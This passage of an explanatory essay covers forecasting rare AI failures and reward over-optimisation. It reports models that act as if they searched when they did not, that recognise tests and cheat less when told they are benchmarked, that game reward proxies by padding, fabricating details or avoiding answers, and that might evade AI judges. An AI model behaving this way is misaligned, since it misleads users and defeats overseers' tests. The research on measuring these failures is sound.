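Testing on real conversations can strengthen the link. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with OpenAI's existing models, had a new model write the next response, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Their least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses,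 but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulated and real environments.

Checking forecasts against real use is much better than assuming that tests are realistic, but it works best for fairly common failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at all would be about 10%.

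### Models that recognise tests

Even a realistic question can be a poor test if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

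Recognising a test when asked does not mean noticing it unprompted or acting on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company does not report how this changed the model's behaviour.
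- In a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1 the figures were 57% and 53%. The researcher who ran this test, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls the results very tentative.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed its results substantially.

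Tests can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Making it look safer is the worse error when the harm is rare, because the tests then show no failures. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails in those. Ten thousand tests without a failure then include only 1,000 informative ones, and the upper bound for a billion uses rises from 300,000 failures to 3 million. Testers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

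### The judge as a proxy

Nobody can read millions of responses, so researchers usually have another AI model, the judge, label the failures. The judge's label is a proxy for harm, and importance sampling estimates how often the judge would label the real model's responses as failures, whether or not those labels are correct.

Small error rates matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a model causes harm once in a million responses, and the judge catches every case but also flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses. Among a million responses, it would flag about 101, of which 100 are false alarms, so the estimated failure rate would be about 100 times too high. People could correct this by reading the 101 responses. If the judge instead missed the one harmful response, they would have to search the nearly one million responses it had passed.

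More samples do not help with harms that the judge cannot recognise. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that escape detection. Williams and colleagues gave their judges the model's written reasoning, which can reveal deception, but future models may reason less openly.

### Forecasts of events without precedent

Some events, such as human extinction, cannot be tested safely. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about such risks, both experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Longterm Wiki gives their median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 as 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The two groups' estimates hardly converged after structured debate.

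The tournament also included questions with nearer deadlines, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting companies to capture far more carbon from the air than they did.

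Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but did not clearly beat the trend rule. The two rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so the rules may do worse when something unprecedented occurs.

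Short-term accuracy also had no clear relationship with people's estimates of long-term risk, so it could not be used to decide which group to believe about extinction. Waiting would not settle the matter quickly either, because both 3% and 0.38% look like good forecasts if nothing happens. About 110 independent risks of this kind would have to pass without any occurring before the evidence favoured the lower figure by 20 to 1. As with the preparedness scores before Covid-19, the forecasts could go untested for decades, and nobody would be left to score them if extinction occurred.

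### Rewarding agreement

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without waiting for an outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If you expect the other team to research the question carefully and report honestly, your best strategy is to do the same.

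They tested a version of this on 1,284 people, who predicted quantities such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather a few weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to win prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The table shows each group's typical error on a standardised scale, where lower is better:

| Prizes awarded for | Error in the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
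|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, people who tried to match the panel did about as well as those rewarded for accuracy, and on the second they did slightly worse. Both groups beat the lottery group. This is good evidence that the rewards encourage effort, but the panel was competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the experiment did not test what happens when nobody's reward depends on the truth.

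Karger and colleagues show how rewarding agreement can go wrong. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could answer 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick search, or zero after no work. Any of these answers can win, because once each person expects the others to give it, nobody gains by changing. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have a reason to do it too, but all three can still win with a wrong answer if they use the same faulty model.

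The rewards can also suppress warnings. A forecaster who finds evidence of a danger that others have missed will lose money by reporting it, unless the other team is likely to find it too. Large teams that share information reduce this risk, which is greatest for unfamiliar dangers that few people understand.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and argue that it would be worth using even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. Over that period, organisers could include questions that will soon have answers and check whether agreement between teams is correlated with accuracy. For extinction by 2100, they would have to assume that the same correlation holds.

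## Machine-learning experiments in which the goal is known

Forecasts of extinction may never be checked against the outcome, but machine-learning researchers can set up experiments in which they can measure the goal. They choose a trusted score to serve as the goal, hide it from the system, optimise a proxy for it and track both. They can then see when the two scores diverge, and repeat the run with a better proxy or more optimisation pressure.

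Most of these experiments use reward models. A company that wants a helpful chatbot asks people which of two responses they prefer, trains a reward model to predict their choices, and uses the model's score to select or train the chatbot's responses. The score is the proxy and people's real preferences are the goal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes *over-optimisation* as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the proxy makes performance on the goal worse.

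### A large model in place of people

The founding experiment in this area comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI. Human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as proxies.

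They applied pressure in two ways. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *Best-of-n selection* does not change the model. It takes n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as the ministry picked one proposal from 1,000.

They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far the system's responses have moved from its starting behaviour. For each response, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised system is to give it, then average over the responses the optimised system gives. For best-of-n, nobody has to measure this. Let u be the chance that a random response scores below a given one. The given response wins only if the other n − 1 all score below it, so selection makes it n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm gives

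KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9. Choosing from 60,000 responses raises it only to 10. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. The formula overstates the divergence when a model repeats itself. If a model has only two possible responses, each equally likely, the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69.

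### The fitted curves

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

The gold score starts at zero, α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses to reach. Halving β would double the peak gain.

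The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar results, so the same KL divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

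Independent normal errors would never make the gold score fall, so the decline must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal failure. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even after extra length stops improving the answers.

The main limitation is that the "true" score was also a model's output. The experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not the gap between the large one and what people want. If both models give high scores to confident mistakes, the experiment counts those mistakes as progress. The systems were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

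### What later work changed

Developers can also train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that performance on the goal rises and then falls with this method too.

But the goal doesn't always follow this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the goal can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then improve, depending on the conditions. A proxy that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing by it does no harm.

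Retraining a proxy on fresh feedback has limited benefits. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining it k times should add β × d × ln k to the final gold score, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. The survey also reports diminishing gains from retraining. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates realigned a proxy with an expert model's scores, but the system over-optimised each updated proxy within 200 training steps. That proxy had learned only from numerical scores, and one that also learned from the expert's written comments was less prone to over-optimisation.

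The gold score often comes from a model too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes for stories on Reddit. The proxies come from the same model family and learn from the gold model's labels, so some of their apparent success may be agreement with the gold model rather than with readers.

### Legal answers that never arrive

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. The model had to finish with "Yes" or "No", within a limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested it on 320 other questions:

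| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The model mostly stopped answering rather than giving more wrong answers. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, which cut off the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether it had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. They trained it only once, and the 65.7% is based on about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability.

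Even with an answer key, the choice of true score matters. During training, the researchers tracked a score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 questions, this works out to an average of 0.10 before training and about 0.04 after. The decline looks small because the model had been close to guessing, and a guess earns about the same average score as no answer. The percentage correct would have been more useful to anyone who needed an answer. A separate warning score, meant to detect responses that only looked expert, failed because it too depended mostly on length.

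### Two equally accurate proxies with opposite faults

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models built from each family. Their gold score was the average of two larger reward models. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy had no matching rise in the gold score. If errors are independent and normal, this share stays fixed as selection gets stricter, but in one run it grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score levelled off and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

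Judged by the average, then, the training was useful and nearly harmless. The researchers also asked about some 300 laws, studies, companies and other things that do not exist, and put 300 ordinary factual questions to the models:

| Model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
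| Qwen, trained on Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before | 95% | 21% |
| Llama, trained on Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, trained on Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy rewarded confident details, while the Llama proxy rewarded the appearance of diligence, such as explaining how to look the answer up. Both had predicted the gold model's preferences correctly in 79.8% of test comparisons, so the usual check on a reward model did not reveal that they would produce opposite faults.

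Wang and colleagues also tried audits, in which the gold score replaced the proxy score for some responses and large discrepancies between the two incurred a fine. They kept the average fine constant and had separate AI judges compare the trained models' responses with the untrained model's. Auditing 20% of responses with small fines gave a win rate of 71.4%. Auditing 2% with large fines gave 67.2%, hardly better than the 66.6% with no audits. Penalising length (60.4%) and using the lower of two proxies' scores (61.4%), both common remedies, did worse than no audits.

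In another version, the audits targeted responses on which two proxies disagreed by more than a set threshold. About 3.7% more responses than expected then fell just below the threshold, much as Chinese provinces finished just under their death ceilings. The excess was 0.1% under random audits, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit optimisation is to stop when the goal peaks. Researchers can see the peak in an experiment, and may be able to predict it with a fitted curve. In other settings they need regular measurements of the goal, which they can't get when outcomes are rare and delayed.

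Stopping early also works only if optimising the proxy helps at first. Sahoo and Shenk measured accuracy on 84 questions at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476. It was 50%, 44% and 33%, respectively. On those figures, the best time to stop was at or near the start.

### Penalising KL divergence

Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the proxy score for KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, and the penalty did not improve it at a given distance, though they suspect this finding is sensitive to the training settings. Wang and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing a collapse in their runs. With a very weak penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 with penalties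 at least ten times stronger.

A low KL divergence does not prove that a model is safe. In the legal experiment, it was only 0.007 when accuracy had dropped to 33%. Training software often reports KL divergence as an average per token. If 0.007 is such an average, the total for a 200-token response would be about 1.5, still much less than the divergence from choosing the best of 1,000 responses.

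For rare harms there is a more basic objection. KL divergence is an average, so a large change in something very unlikely adds little to it. Raising the risk of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100 costs only

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08.

That is about a seventieth of the divergence from choosing the best of 1,000 responses.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, and that the extreme scores are all error. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A model that produces them once in 100 responses raises its average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A model that produces scores above a million once in 10,000 responses raises its average by at least 100, at a divergence of 0.003. The reward grows while the penalty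 shrinks, and performance on the goal hardly changes because nearly all the responses are the same as before.

The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues found no way to raise the average score much with little divergence in the medium-sized reward model they searched. Giving its highest-scoring known response 1% of the time would have added about 0.02 to the average score, with a divergence of 13.35. If errors were light-tailed and independent, performance on the goal would keep rising as developers loosened the penalty, so the researchers suspect that the decline in the OpenAI experiment came from errors that were not independent.

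Capping the proxy score removes the heavy tail, but can also remove information about how extreme an outcome is. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which could receive the same reward for a huge loss as for an even larger one. The same problem would apply to a system meant to avoid disasters.

### A penalty suited to correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the reason people choose a proxy, which is that it goes with the goal in ordinary behaviour. Measure the proxy m and the goal g in standard deviations from their ordinary averages, and let r be their correlation. Then

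m = r × g + e,

where e is unrelated to g in ordinary behaviour and has a variance of 1 − r². Optimisation can change the average of e, but only as far as it changes behaviour. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures that change by averaging the squared proportional change in how often each situation and action occurs. The average of e can rise by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so

gain in g ≥ (gain in m − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

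With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 4, the goal must improve by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 9, the lower limit would be −0.375, so the goal might have got worse. The formula suggests penalising the square root of χ², more heavily when the correlation is weak. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

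The χ² penalty increases much more than KL divergence when something rare becomes common. In the disaster example, where KL divergence was 0.08, χ² is about 100. The penalty also compares the situations a system reaches, as well as its choices. In a diabetes simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each choice only a little but leads to very different blood sugar levels.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in several simulations. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short journeys. Self-driving cars that optimised speed alone blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The table gives scores on the goal, where higher is better:

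| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Blood sugar (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

The χ² penalty did best in all four columns, clearly so for blood sugar. But these results are for the best penalty strength tried, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the goal.

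The correlation is also hard to estimate when disasters are rare. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal in everyday cases but does not reflect a disaster that happens once in a million cases and lowers the goal by 1,000 of its everyday standard deviations. The disaster doubles the variance of the goal and cuts the true correlation to about 0.64. Designers who sampled 10,000 cases would see no disaster 99% of the time, and would then set the penalty at little more than half the proper strength.

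### Quantilisers

*Quantilisation* is the method, described in *Embedded Agency*, of picking at random from the best-scoring options. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The options are ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and the quantiliser keeps the best-scoring fraction q of them.

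Let D(a) be how often action a occurs in ordinary behaviour. The quantiliser discards everything below the cut-off and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so it chooses each action with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out this step formally. If an action does harm h(a), which is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a).

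Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its ordinary level. With q = 1% and an ordinary disaster risk of one in a million, the risk is at most one in 10,000. It gets that high only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. Best-of-n has a similar bound because it can't make any response more than n times as likely. Choosing the best of 1,000 could raise the same one-in-a-million risk to one in 1,000.

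The guarantee depends on how safe the starting behaviour is. If 10,000 records of ordinary behaviour contain no disasters, the risk from ordinary behaviour could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, and the 1% quantiliser could raise that to 3%. Showing that the ordinary risk is below one in a million would take about three million records without a disaster.

Repeated choices weaken the quantiliser's bound further. If a system made 10,000 decisions a day, each as risky as the bound allows, it would cause a disaster a day on average, compared with one every 100 days ordinarily. The risk can also grow when a disaster takes several unusual steps. If it requires two independent actions that each occur once in 1,000 cases, its ordinary risk is one in a million. A 1% quantiliser that chose each step separately could raise the chance of each action to one in 10, and the chance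 of both to one in 100. Choosing whole plans at once restores the original bound, but requires people to know how often whole plans occur. MIRI reports that quantilisers do poorly in repeated games.

Carey adds that the guarantee requires a limit on how beneficial the effects omitted from the proxy can be. Without such a limit, large hidden benefits could offset large hidden harms in ordinary behaviour, and the quantiliser might select only the harms. Only imitating ordinary behaviour would then keep a guarantee.

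Carey tested quantilisers in three simple simulated tasks, and they beat full optimisation of the proxy in all three. A quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only in the task with a hopping robot. In the other two, a car on a hill and a pinball game, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilisers outperformed the baselines is therefore too strong. The guarantee applied only in the pinball task.

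### Rare harms and average scores

Most of these experiments would miss a rare harm even if optimisation made it much more common. Wang and colleagues scored responses to 500 prompts every ten steps. If training raised the rate of a failure from one in a million responses to one in 10,000, a single check would have about a 5% chance of including at least one failure. If each failure scored five standard deviations below normal, the average score would fall by about 0.0005 standard deviations, far too little to notice.

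Their questions about nonexistent laws and companies suggest a partial solution. Models rarely invent details about such things in ordinary use, mainly because people rarely ask about them. When somebody does ask, the models invent details most of the time, so researchers can find the problem with a few hundred questions, but only if they already suspect it.

Some harms are rare even when someone asks the right question. Researchers would have to estimate their frequency before and after training, for instance by importance sampling, to see whether optimisation increases them. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues did this. Researchers could also build a rare harm into a simulation, give it a known ordinary frequency and a high proxy score, and check whether a penalty or a quantiliser limits its frequency. About 30,000 runs without the harm would be enough to confirm a limit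 of one in 10,000. A simulation can easily provide that many trials, which a maternity clinic could not. But the result would apply only to a harm that the researchers had already thought of.
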